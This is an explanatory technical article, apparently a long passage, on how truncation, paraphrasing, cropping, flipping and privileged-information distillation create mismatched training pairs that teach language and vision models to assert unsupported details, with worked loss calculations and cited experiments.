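# How Cropping, Paraphrasing, Truncation and Dropped Context Teach Models to Assert Unsupported Things

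## What makes a training pair consistent

Language models and image-captioning models learn from examples that pair an input with the output developers want. Before training, software usually changes these examples by cropping and flipping images, rewording sentences, cutting long documents to a fixed length and leaving out surrounding material. Most of these changes do no harm, and many help. But some remove or alter the evidence for an output and leave the output unchanged, which teaches the model to state things its input does not support. Researchers classify this behaviour as hallucination, which means fluent output that the input or the facts do not support.

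For example, a team might collect thousands of news articles and their summaries to teach a model to summarise. One article is about an earthquake and mentions only in its last sentence that the earthquake struck on Monday morning. Its summary reads "An earthquake struck the coast on Monday morning." The article exceeds the pipeline's word limit, so the pipeline cuts the last sentence but leaves the summary unchanged. The model is then trained to write "on Monday morning" from an article that no longer gives the day.

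The article and its summary form a training pair, which consists of an input and the target output that the team trains the model to produce from it. A transformation is any change that a pipeline makes to an input or a target before training. Some transformations are deliberate, as when developers flip photographs to get more variety from the same collection (augmentation). Others are incidental, such as truncation, which cuts a text at a fixed point to fit a length limit. A statement is supported if it follows from the input as the model receives it. A pair is mismatched if its target includes a statement that the input contradicts or does not support. The earthquake pair was consistent when it was stored but became mismatched before it reached the model.

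### What training does with the pair

Text models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. In logarithms it becomes a sum, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, write in the following form, with x for the input and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output:

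log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that this sum rises for the targets. Developers usually describe this as reducing the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token. If the model gives "Monday" a probability of one half, the loss at that token is about 0.69. At a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6, and at certainty it is zero.

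The formula has no term for whether x contains the day. On the truncated pair, a high probability for "Monday" gives a low loss, exactly as it would with the full article. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the most basic reason for hallucination, since the objective is to continue the text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can be false.

Models are trained this way at least twice. Pretraining uses next-token prediction on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues it on a far smaller set of pairs to adapt the model to a task such as summarising or answering questions.

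### Truth, support and what the model knows

Whether "Monday morning" is a good target depends on the standard one holds it to, and the standards come apart easily.

The simplest test of a training pair is whether its target is true. If an earthquake struck on Monday, a summary that says so is true even when a length limit has cut the day from the input. Whether the summary is supported is a separate test that depends only on the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unsupported. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is supported but false.

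Consistency also depends on what the particular model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) splits a target into single claims and counts the pair as consistent only if the base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning) knows every claim that the prompt doesn't already provide. Since nobody can read a model's knowledge off its parameters, the paper tests each of these claims with five differently worded questions and samples two answers to each question. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions draw a confirming answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one. By this test, one small model, Qwen3-4B, knew 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims in a collection of crowd-written assistant replies.

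An answer can also be consistent with the training data but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, which matches its training data but is wrong after the 2024 Paris games.

For images, the counterpart of knowledge is perception. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish et al., 2024) discusses a photograph whose caption mentions three limousines parked beneath a monorail track. The caption is true and the image supports it. But in the paper's worked example, a small model gives the right number in only four of ten tries, so the software changes "three limousines" to "vehicles" before fine-tuning. The three models compared in the paper each failed to make out a somewhat different set of details. A caption can suit one model and be too detailed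 for another, so nobody can tell whether a pair meets this standard by looking at the pair alone.

### Recall without a passage

Without the article, the input is only the question "On what day did the earthquake strike?" and the target is "Monday". Developers are right to train and test models on pairs like this, which they do constantly, even though the input gives no support for the answer.

The evidence for the answer is in the pretraining text. The question requires the model to recall it and doesn't imply that the answer comes from a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) test this ability with 2,104 questions. They required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, reasoning that practically all large models are trained on it.

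The task decides whether an output should be judged against its input or against world knowledge. An instruction to summarise an article implies that the summary comes from the article. Li and colleagues use world knowledge to judge open-ended tasks such as story writing, where the input is incomplete and the model must supply new material. They use the input to judge tasks such as translation and summarisation, where it holds everything the output needs. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that researchers tolerate very little unsupported material in summaries but rather more in chat, where replies should also be engaging.

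For recall, the working standard is what the model knows, and two experiments suggest that this matters. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts that it reliably knew and 8,000 that it never got right. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the training set contained only familiar facts, accuracy held steady. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to interference, in which new facts disturb stored ones about similar-looking names, and less to a learned habit of guessing. A training method that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Developers can therefore manage the risk from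 unfamiliar targets without banning teaching by recall.

Becker and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of known claims in the targets. When all the claims were known, 84.7% of the checkable claims in the model's later descriptions of people, places and things passed a fact-check, compared with 78.7% when half were known and 79.0% when none were. On biographies, the figures were 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%. Part of the difference comes from caution, since the model trained on all-known targets declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, while the other two declined 13 and 4. The number of claims per training reply also differed somewhat between the three sets.

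### How a pair breaks

In the earthquake pair, the input lost evidence: nothing false was added to the article, but it no longer gives the day. Cropping can remove evidence from pictures in the same way. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023), a survey, warns that a crop can remove the signs of disease that the accompanying report describes. A related fault is context-dropping, where the pipeline leaves out material that the target's writer could see, such as the earlier turns of a conversation.

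A pipeline can also change an input's meaning without shortening it. Suppose paraphrasing software changes "Monday morning" to "Sunday night" in an article, while the summary keeps "Monday morning". The input now contradicts the target, and a model that copies the day from the article gets a higher loss than one that ignores the article. The same survey's example is a chest image that the pipeline flips left to right while the paired report still describes the left lung.

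Some pairs are inconsistent before any transformation, because whoever wrote the target had evidence that was never in the input. For example, the person who summarised the earthquake article might also have seen a seismologist's bulletin and added a magnitude that the article never gave. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied XSum, a dataset that pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for them. Those sentences often include true details that appear nowhere else in the article; one dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year missing from the rest of the text. Most pairs in WikiBio, which uses the fact box of a Wikipedia biography as input and the page's opening sentence as target, have the same defect, according to figures that Ji and colleagues cite. A developer can repair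 a cropped pair by restoring the lost sentence, but has to fix pairs like these by trimming the target or finding the missing source.

Maynez and colleagues also drew a distinction that most later work has adopted. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the input, so the output typically contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that dates an earthquake to 2020. Changing the date to "2015" is intrinsic, and adding a flood that the document never mentions is extrinsic. The "Monday" in our target is extrinsic after truncation but intrinsic after the bad paraphrase.

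Maynez and colleagues accept extrinsic details in a summary if they are true. This is risky, because in their data more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that human annotators found in model-written summaries were wrong. The journalists could add facts safely because they knew them, but there is no guarantee that the details a model learns to add will be true.

The meanings of these terms have changed across papers. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data, and classify statements that the input does not support as intrinsic, which would reclassify the truncated "Monday". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the change through several competing schemes. The older definitions are more practical for checking training pairs, because anyone with the input and the target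 can apply them without searching a pretraining corpus.

### The same flip, harmless and harmful

Developers call a transformation label-preserving if the original target is still correct for the changed input. Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, give the formal version. If x is the original input and x′ is anything the transformation can make of it, then

P(y | x) = P(y | x′)

The correct labels and their probabilities are the same before and after the transformation. The examples given are small rotations, added noise and changes of brightness. Whether the equation holds also depends on the content of the target, y, so these operations are not always safe.

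A photograph of a cat still matches the label "cat" after it is mirrored, but mirroring a photograph of a table makes the caption "the cup is left of the plate" false. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) notes that flipping suits ordinary object photographs but is unsafe for digits and text, and that a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9.

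| Transformation | Target that stays correct | Target that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | "cat" | "the cup is left of the plate" |
| Half-turn rotation | "cat" | the digit 6 |
| Colour change | "a car" | "a red car" |
| Length limit that removes the day | "an earthquake struck the coast" | "an earthquake struck on Monday morning" |

Careful teams consider whether changing an image would make its caption wrong. In *Robust Change Captioning in Remote Sensing* (2025), which deals with captions for pairs of aerial images, the researchers kept captions unchanged after blurring or brightening the images and rewrote them after mirroring or rotating. In *Augment the Pairs*, Yi, Uzkent and colleagues (2023) skipped the colour change whenever a caption contained a colour word. When they flipped an image, they edited the caption. Exchanging "left" and "right" produced errors in some phrases,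 so they drew up a list of compounds such as "leftmost" for the software to handle.

### Why nobody notices

A mismatched pair raises no error during training, because the truncated article and the summary are both valid text. Someone who checks the stored dataset finds the full article beside an accurate summary, since the article is truncated later, in memory. The held-out examples that a team uses to measure progress usually pass through the same length limit, so a model that supplies "Monday" without support from its input scores well on those too. Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text is also hard to catch at first glance, because it reads as fluent and natural and seems to rest on real context.

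In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an inconsistency in how they trained their own system, which marks the region of a photograph that an editing program has altered. Its input is the original image, the edited image and the editing instruction, and its target is a mask over the altered region. During training, the code flipped both images and the mask half of the time but left the instruction unchanged, so an instruction about the lamp on the left could accompany a mask on the right. Such left-or-right wording occurs in 5.7% of the samples, so flipping half of them put about 2.9% of training samples at risk. They then retrained the system without flips for those instructions. Its agreement with masks drawn by people, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 77.35 to 78.66 on one test set and from 72.05 to 72.62 on another, with improvements in 14 of 16 categories of edit. The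 gains are small, as expected given how little of the data was at risk. Even with the fault, the system had the highest average score on both test sets among the methods they compared, so its scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

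## Why a model learns to state details its input does not contain

A model trained on a single truncated earthquake article could memorise the word "Monday". With thousands of truncated articles, many inputs look alike to the model but have targets that name different days. The model then gets its lowest loss by giving each day a probability equal to how often it appears in those targets. This follows from the loss function alone, so making the model larger doesn't change it.

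### The best available guess

Take two articles that differ only in their last sentence, where one gives Monday and the other Tuesday. Once the pipeline cuts that sentence, the two inputs are identical, but the summaries still name different days. The model has to give the same probabilities both times. If it gives "Monday" a probability of a and "Tuesday" the rest, its average loss at that word is

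−½ log a − ½ log(1 − a)

The average loss is lowest at a = ½, where it is 0.69. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to Monday has a low loss on one summary and a high loss on the other, and its average is 1.20.

The general result needs a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the earthquake example |
|---|---|---|
| X | the full input | the whole article |
| Y | the target | the summary, or just its weekday |
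| T | the transformation | the length limit |
| Z = T(X) | what the model receives | the truncated article |
| p(y \| X) | how likely the target y is, given the full input | near 1 for the day in the article |
| q(y \| z) | the probability the model gives to y when it receives z | its guess at the day |

For any particular input z, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y | z) log q(y | z) = H(Y | Z = z) + KL(p ‖ q)

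The sum runs over all possible targets y. H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the target remains for someone who has z, and the model has no influence on it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So the best predictor is

q(y | z) = p(y | z) = E[p(y | X) | T(X) = z]

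The E stands for an average over all the full inputs that the transformation turns into z, weighted by how often each occurs. The formula assumes that the transformation does not depend on the target, which is true of a length limit or a random crop. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value, and *On Experiments* (2025) sets out this property of log loss in general form.

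### The price of lost evidence

With the full input, the best achievable loss is H(Y | X), the average uncertainty about the target that remains once X is known. With the transformed input it is H(Y | Z). The difference is the loss that no training can remove:

extra loss = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)

Here I(Y; X) is the mutual information between target and input, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The extra loss cannot be negative, because processing an input never adds information about the target. It is zero exactly when Z keeps all the information X contains about Y. Cropping the sofa out of a photograph of a cat loses no information about the target "cat", but it does lose information about the target "a cat on a sofa".

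In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) define the benefit of a piece of evidence as how much it lowers a predictor's best achievable loss. Under log loss, this benefit is the mutual information between the evidence and the target. They also prove that if the target has at least three possible values, mutual information is the only such measure, up to a scale factor, that never rises when someone recodes the target without losing anything relevant.

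### A thousand summaries

Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs of articles and summaries. Every full article and its summary name the weekday of an event, but cutting articles to the length limit removes the day from 300 of them. The seven days are equally common, and nothing else in an article hints at the day.

For the 700 intact articles, the model learns to copy the day. For the other 300, the formula gives each day a probability of one in seven. The model still names a day every time, because every target included one. On a fresh batch with the same damage, it would get about 43 of the 300 right by luck and about 257 wrong.

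The full articles carry log 7 ≈ 1.95 nats of information about the day (nats measure information using natural logarithms). After truncation, the inputs carry 70% of that on average, or 1.36 nats. The difference, 0.58 nats per pair, is extra loss that the model cannot avoid.

If the team had also deleted the day from those 300 summaries, the model would have learned to leave it out, by the same rule. The effect is proportional, so if only 30 of the 300 summaries omit the day, the ideal model omits it in a tenth of such cases.

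These figures assume that the model samples its words according to their probabilities. Developers can instead have it always choose the most probable word. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, a 2026 paper on models that decide which measurement to take next, points out that the accuracy of such a model has a ceiling that depends only on how ambiguous its input is, whatever the network's design. If all days are equally common, the expected number of errors is the same with either method. If 28% of the events fell on a Monday and 12% on each other day, always choosing the most probable word would produce 216 errors, against about 251 with sampling, but the model would report Monday for every event with a missing day.

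### Why the guesses come out as assertions

The ideal model in this example is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies. It gives Wednesday one chance in seven, and the answer is Wednesday one time in seven. But readers see only the sentence "An earthquake struck the coast on Wednesday", which the model words the same way when it has copied the day from the article.

The model will not write "probably on Wednesday" or "the article does not give the day". The formula averages over the 1,000 targets, and none of them contains such words, so their probability is zero.

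Reweighting the data does not help. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Look Before You LEAP* for a student model that learns to match a teacher model's answers. If the teacher never produces a word in a given situation, the best student never produces it either, however the developers weight the teacher's answers. If the teacher gives the word a probability of at most 1%, so does the best student. By the same reasoning, a team that wants its model to leave out missing days needs some target summaries that do so, and giving more weight to some of its existing summaries cannot replace them.

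Dai and colleagues report a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers masked the relevant part of the picture, the original model abstained on 74% of questions. Four published student models, whose teachers had seen the relevant part enlarged, abstained at rates 25 to 45.5 percentage points lower.

### Changes that keep the information and break the meaning

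The information formula measures how much information a transformation destroys, but a transformation that destroys none can still teach a model to make false statements. Suppose paraphrasing software moves every day of the week in the articles back by one, so that "Monday" becomes "Sunday", and leaves the summaries unchanged. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, so no information is lost and the extra loss is zero. The model reaches a perfect training score by writing the day after the one it reads. When it is then given an unaltered article about an earthquake on Monday, it writes that the earthquake happened on Tuesday.

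Random changes lose information and also distort the mapping from inputs to targets. Suppose the software replaces the day in 300 of the 1,000 articles with one of the other six, chosen at random. When an input mentions Monday, the target is "Monday" 70% of the time and each of the other days 5% of the time.

| Change to the 1,000 articles | Unavoidable extra loss per pair | What the ideal model does with an intact article |
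|---|---|---|
| Remove the day from 300 | 0.58 nats | copies the day |
| Replace the day in 300 with a random other day | 1.15 nats | gives the correct day a probability of 0.70 |
| Move the day back by one in all 1,000 | 0 | writes the wrong day every time |

When the day is missing, the model can detect the damage and guess only in those articles. An article with a replaced day looks just like an intact one, so the best the model can do is rely less on the day given in both.

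Random mirroring of images has the same effect. If a team mirrors half of its photographs and leaves the captions unchanged, a picture with the cup to the left of the plate comes with "left" in its caption about as often as "right". The ideal model then chooses between the two words at random, even for photographs that nobody has mirrored, unless something in the picture, such as lettering, shows whether it was flipped.

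### From guessing to ignoring the evidence

When a length limit cuts off some articles, the formula predicts that the model will guess on those and copy faithfully from complete ones. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, argue that truncation can also cause errors when the input is complete. They use an earthquake summary much like the one here, and a program file that imports a component called DecoderModel and uses it further down. If truncation separates the import from the use, the model learns to write "DecoderModel" without the import in its input. Later, it may write "DecoderModel" even in a file that imports EncoderModel.

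Ding and colleagues support the argument by analysing an artificial language with two symbols, 0 and 1. A fair coin toss decides the first symbol of each sequence. Every later symbol repeats the first with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. The first symbol is like a fact at the top of a document, and the others like later mentions of it, some of them mistaken.

Model A trains on full sequences. Model B trains on the same sequences after truncation has split off the first symbol, so its training data never contains that symbol together with the ones that depend on it. Both models have unlimited data and fit it perfectly.

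Now set p to 0.9 and give both models a complete sequence that begins with 0. Model A correctly gives a probability of 0.9 to another 0. Model B treats the opening 0 as just one more mention of a fact it cannot see. By its reckoning, the hidden fact is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the chance of another 0 is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The average losses on this first predicted symbol are

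- Model A: −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats
- Model B: −0.9 log 0.82 − 0.1 log 0.18 ≈ 0.350 nats

An increase of 8% is an average over easy and hard cases, so it understates the error in the hard ones. Suppose the sequence begins 0, 1, 1. Only the first symbol matters, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.9. The formula that Ding and colleagues derive for model B gives 0 a probability of 0.18. The first symbol is in the input, but the two mistaken 1s outweigh it. Only about one sequence in a hundred starts with two such mistakes in a row.

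Model B's disadvantage eventually fades as a sequence gets longer, because the later symbols together reveal the first. It fades faster when p is high. Ding and colleagues compare this to a document that repeats a lost fact soon after the cut, so the cut does no lasting damage.

The example is deliberately extreme, since model B never trains on a complete sequence. Real pipelines leave many documents whole. If half of the training sequences were complete and nothing marked which ones, the ideal model would give the second 0 a probability of 0.86, halfway between A and B. If it could tell fragments from whole documents, it would predict the whole ones correctly. So the more a fragment looks like the start of a document, the more the result matters. Ding and colleagues offer the example as intuition and say that a rigorous theory for transformers, the networks behind current language models,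 would be difficult. The language models they pretrained with fewer truncations hallucinated less.

### Students that cannot see what the teacher saw

In distillation, a teacher model produces the targets that a student model is trained on. Developers often give the teacher information the student does not get, such as a worked solution. This creates the same problem as a length limit, since the target depends on something missing from the student's input.

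Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, coined the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between teacher and student. Their main proposition concerns a student that is flexible enough to represent any behaviour based on its own observations. The best imitation it can learn is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

S is the full situation, f(S) is the part the student observes, o is one such observation, and π is the probability of each action. The formula is the same as the earlier one, but with different letters. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations it cannot tell apart.

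When a student imitates a teacher who has more information, it can average the teacher's good decisions into a bad one. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. The first needs a code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The others open freely, but only one of them, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so with four doors, it learns to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −0.67. It would do better to learn the code and collect 1 every time, but it can't learn the code by imitation because the teacher never enters it. Entering the code, like writing the missing "day unknown" summary, is a sensible choice for someone without the evidence, but a fully informed teacher has no reason to demonstrate it.

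*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of this result for language models. At each point in an answer, the student sees z, the problem and the text so far, while the teacher also sees a reference solution R. The best student gives each possible next token the average of the probabilities the teacher would give it under the different solutions consistent with z. Its remaining loss is I(A; R | Z = z), the information about the next token A that only the solution supplies. The student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average.

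The gap closes if the teacher's choice does not depend on its extra information once the student's observation is fixed. *RAIL* (2026) gives this condition for imitation learning in general. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a method for building training data for tool-using assistants, uses the same kind of calculation to justify leaving out actions that depend on hidden information.

A teacher that always succeeds can still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this for strings of zeros and ones that count as correct only if all their symbols match. The student picks each symbol at random with equal probability, so with ten symbols it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last symbol of the student's practice string and recommends that symbol at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the string itself. But the student has no information about that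 symbol at any position, so it best matches the teacher by choosing zero or one with equal probability, as it did before training.

More reasoning cannot supply details missing from the input, because, as Dai and colleagues show, text a student writes from its own input adds no information about what that input lacks. However, they distinguish evidence that is absent from evidence that the model fails to make out. In their image experiments, the student saw the whole picture and the teacher saw an enlarged crop. The relevant detail took up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual tokens and 68% of the teacher's. The student could in principle recover everything by zooming in, but until it does, it averages over the possibilities as if the detail were missing.

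### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can lead the model to treat its own arbitrary guess as fact.

In their example, one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and the results, but the records do not include what the expert knew. Before the expert chooses, the model rightly gives each box a one-half probability of holding the prize. If it sees the expert open box 1, it can rightly conclude that the prize is there.

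When the model makes the choice itself, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. It picks box 1 at random and predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone who opened box 1 in its data found the prize, but the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In the records, the expert's hidden knowledge caused both the choice and the result, but it plays no part in the model's own choice.

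Much the same can happen in a summary. In the training data, writers who wrote "Monday" had read the full article, so the word was good evidence about the event. When the model picks "Monday" at random, the word is no longer evidence, but the model continues as if a well-informed writer had chosen it, and might go on to describe the start of the working week.

The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which reveals nothing about its causes. In the notation of causal inference, with do(box 1) for the model's own choice,

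P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where a model has to imitate an expert who favours the best arm, without knowing which arm is best. They tested two methods, with three runs of 20 rounds each. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it found the best arm in all three.

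Training can teach the correct behaviour. The model makes its own choice, the expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the expert's choice becomes the training target. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training. Recorded examples are not enough, because once the model departs from the recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

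The two calculations nearly agree when the prompt almost fully determines what the writer knew. They differ most when the prompt is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more, as with a truncated article.

### Augmentation when some labels are already wrong

The data being augmented often already contains errors. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) analyse what happens when augmentation transforms inputs but keeps their labels, some of which are wrong. They wanted to explain earlier experiments in which augmentation helped a great deal when the wrong labels were random, even with 80% of labels wrong, but helped little and sometimes hurt when the errors depended on the content. Mismatches from cropping and truncation also depend on the content, because whether a cut creates a mismatch depends on what it removes.

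Their central result limits the share of wrong labels, η, that training can tolerate while its error stays below a chosen level ε:

η < (ε − σΔₓ) / (σΔᵧ)

Here σ is how steeply the loss can change as a prediction changes, Δₓ is the average distance the transformation moves an input, and Δᵧ is the average size of a label error. With illustrative values of ε = 0.3 and σ = Δᵧ = 1, the limit is 30% without augmentation and 20% if Δₓ is 0.1. The Δₓ term adds to the error bound even when every label is correct, so Zheng and Teng conclude that augmentation always introduces some bias.

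That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. The results are upper bounds on the error, and a looser bound does not mean a larger error. They also rest on assumptions such as a convex loss (one with a single valley), which deep networks do not have. More importantly for mismatched pairs, Δₓ measures how far an input moves, not how much its meaning changes. It is large when a photograph of a cat is mirrored, which is harmless, and small when an article loses one weekday, which is harmful.

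Zheng and Teng also offer conditions for telling when augmentation hurts. One compares how far an input moves with how far it can move before the correct prediction changes, which is closer to the idea of a label-preserving transformation. Another, meant to separate helpful from harmful augmentation, requires a difference between two distances to reach a threshold. This condition cannot be met if predictions lie between 0 and v, because the difference is then at most v and the threshold is at least 2v.

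### Where real networks depart from the ideal

The formulas describe a model with unlimited data that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training sets are finite, and each truncated article comes with one summary. A model that sees the same pair several times can learn to associate the village with "Monday". Its training loss then drops below the minimum, which applies only to new data. When the model summarizes an article about the next earthquake in the same village, it may write "Monday" with undue confidence.

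Two papers on self-distillation, in which teacher and student are copies of the same model, trace this to the individual training steps. According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the part of the loss that the student cannot remove keeps disturbing its training. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes how this happens. Each step pushes the student towards both the average of the teacher's answers and the hidden solution to the current problem. The first push dominates early and improves the student. As the student nears the average, the second takes over, and the student starts to associate problems with their specific solutions. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, likewise warn that overly informative hints lead students to memorise shortcuts that are unavailable at test time.

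Averaging is optimal under log loss, but some distillation methods instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Dai and colleagues calculate that the best student under this loss exaggerates the majority answer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 when 70% of indistinguishable cases have that answer, and 0.998 when 90% do. Such a student is overconfident even with unlimited data. Other methods cap how much each possible token can add to the loss, and Hossain and colleagues' proposition does not cover them.

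Some departures from the ideal case reduce the harm. For example, a model that read about the earthquake during pretraining may recall the right day, so its guesses can be right more often than one time in seven. But the formulas don't describe how a network generalises from damaged inputs to intact ones. The ideal predictor treats every distinct input separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from 300 articles without a day can affect how it reads the other 700. The size of that effect can only be found by experiment.

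## Cropped images, mixed images and captions with too much detail

Mismatched pairs are easy to study in image classification because each target is a single label, and anyone can check whether a cropped image still shows what the label names. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes such as "zebra" and "barn spider". Most modern vision models train on random crops of their images.

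### How random resized cropping works

Random resized cropping makes a fresh crop each time a photograph comes up in training. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Draw the crop's share of the image area, anywhere from 8% to 100%, with all values equally likely.
2. Draw its shape, normally between 3:4 and 4:3.
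3. Cut out a rectangle of that size and shape at a random position.
4. Resize it to a fixed square, typically 224 by 224 pixels.

The label stays the same. The average crop keeps 54% of the photograph, but about one in eight keeps less than a fifth. At the 8% limit, an object still in view covers 12.5 times as much of the picture as before.

A crop sometimes leaves out the labelled object. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) shows a crop of a zebra photograph with no zebra in it, and three crops of a train photograph with no train. *Label Refinery* (Bagherinezhad, Horton and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph labelled "Persian cat" that also contains a ball. One crop contains the ball but not the cat. A trained classifier labels that crop "golf ball", but standard training would require the answer "Persian cat".

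### How often the crop misses the object

In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimated how often random crops miss the labelled object. They took 100 random crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and compared them with the boxes that mark the labelled objects. About 8% of the crops did not overlap the box at all.

They also report that only 23.5% of crops had an "intersection over union" above 50%. This measure divides the area that the crop and the box share by the total area they cover together. It overstates the problem, because a close-up of a zebra's flank lies entirely inside the box and shows plenty of stripes, yet scores only 10% if it covers a tenth of the box. The 8% figure understates the problem, since a crop that contains only the tip of a tail counts as overlapping. The share of crops that don't support their label is therefore probably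 above 8%, but we can't tell from the boxes by how much.

Yun and colleagues then built ReLabel, a system that gives every crop its own label. It starts with a strong classifier trained on extra data. Such a network normally averages its findings across the whole image to give one answer. They removed the averaging step, which leaves a 15 by 15 grid of cells, each with a score for every class. They stored these grids once, keeping only the top five classes per image to save space. During training, the software pools the scores from the part of the grid under the crop and turns them into probabilities. A photograph labelled "sheepdog" that also shows a terrier can yield crops labelled partly "sheepdog" and partly "terrier".

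ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 77.5% of validation images correctly with the original labels and 78.9% with ReLabel. When the strong classifier gave a single label to each whole photograph, accuracy stayed at 77.5%. When it gave a single label to each crop, accuracy rose to 78.4%. Matching labels to crops therefore added about 0.9 percentage points, and allowing several labels per crop added the rest.

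The gain is small, given that the fault affects at least one crop in twelve. One likely reason is that crops without the object often look different from the test images. A network can learn to make low-confidence predictions for patches of grass and sky and still recognise a zebra.

### Why cropping raises accuracy anyway

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with and without random resized cropping. Its accuracy was 70.1% with cropping and 63.5% without, so cropping raises accuracy by several times as much as its wrong labels lower it.

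Most of the benefit seems to come from showing objects in different places. Shifting the image by up to 30% before taking a fixed central crop gave 69.1%, while central crops of random size gave 67.8%. Random crops also make it harder for a network to memorise particular photographs, since it rarely gets the same crop twice.

The benefit disappears if too many of the crops are small. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range of crop sizes at 8% to 100% of the image but changed how often each size came up. When the average crop kept only about 16% of the image, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the same as with no cropping. They attribute this to objects appearing much larger in training than in testing. Small crops also miss the object more often, which would have lowered accuracy too.

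The effect of cropping also depends on the size of the dataset. On ordinary ImageNet, Touvron and colleagues found that a small vision transformer lost 0.9 points without random resized cropping. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, they got better results from a gentler method that keeps most of the picture. They argue that a network trained on more photographs benefits less from artificial variety, so the drawbacks of aggressive cropping start to outweigh its benefits. Besides cutting out some objects, aggressive cropping distorts the proportions and apparent size of others, both of which the gentler method preserves.

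A crop without the object can still be useful if the training target is not a label. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) studied networks that learn by matching two altered versions of the same scan. Crops as small as 8% of the scan could leave the object in only one version. But cropping was still the most effective transformation in the standard set for two tasks that depend on recognising an object, perhaps because many pairs still showed parts of the object in both versions, which let the network learn their textures and shapes.

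### The classes that lose

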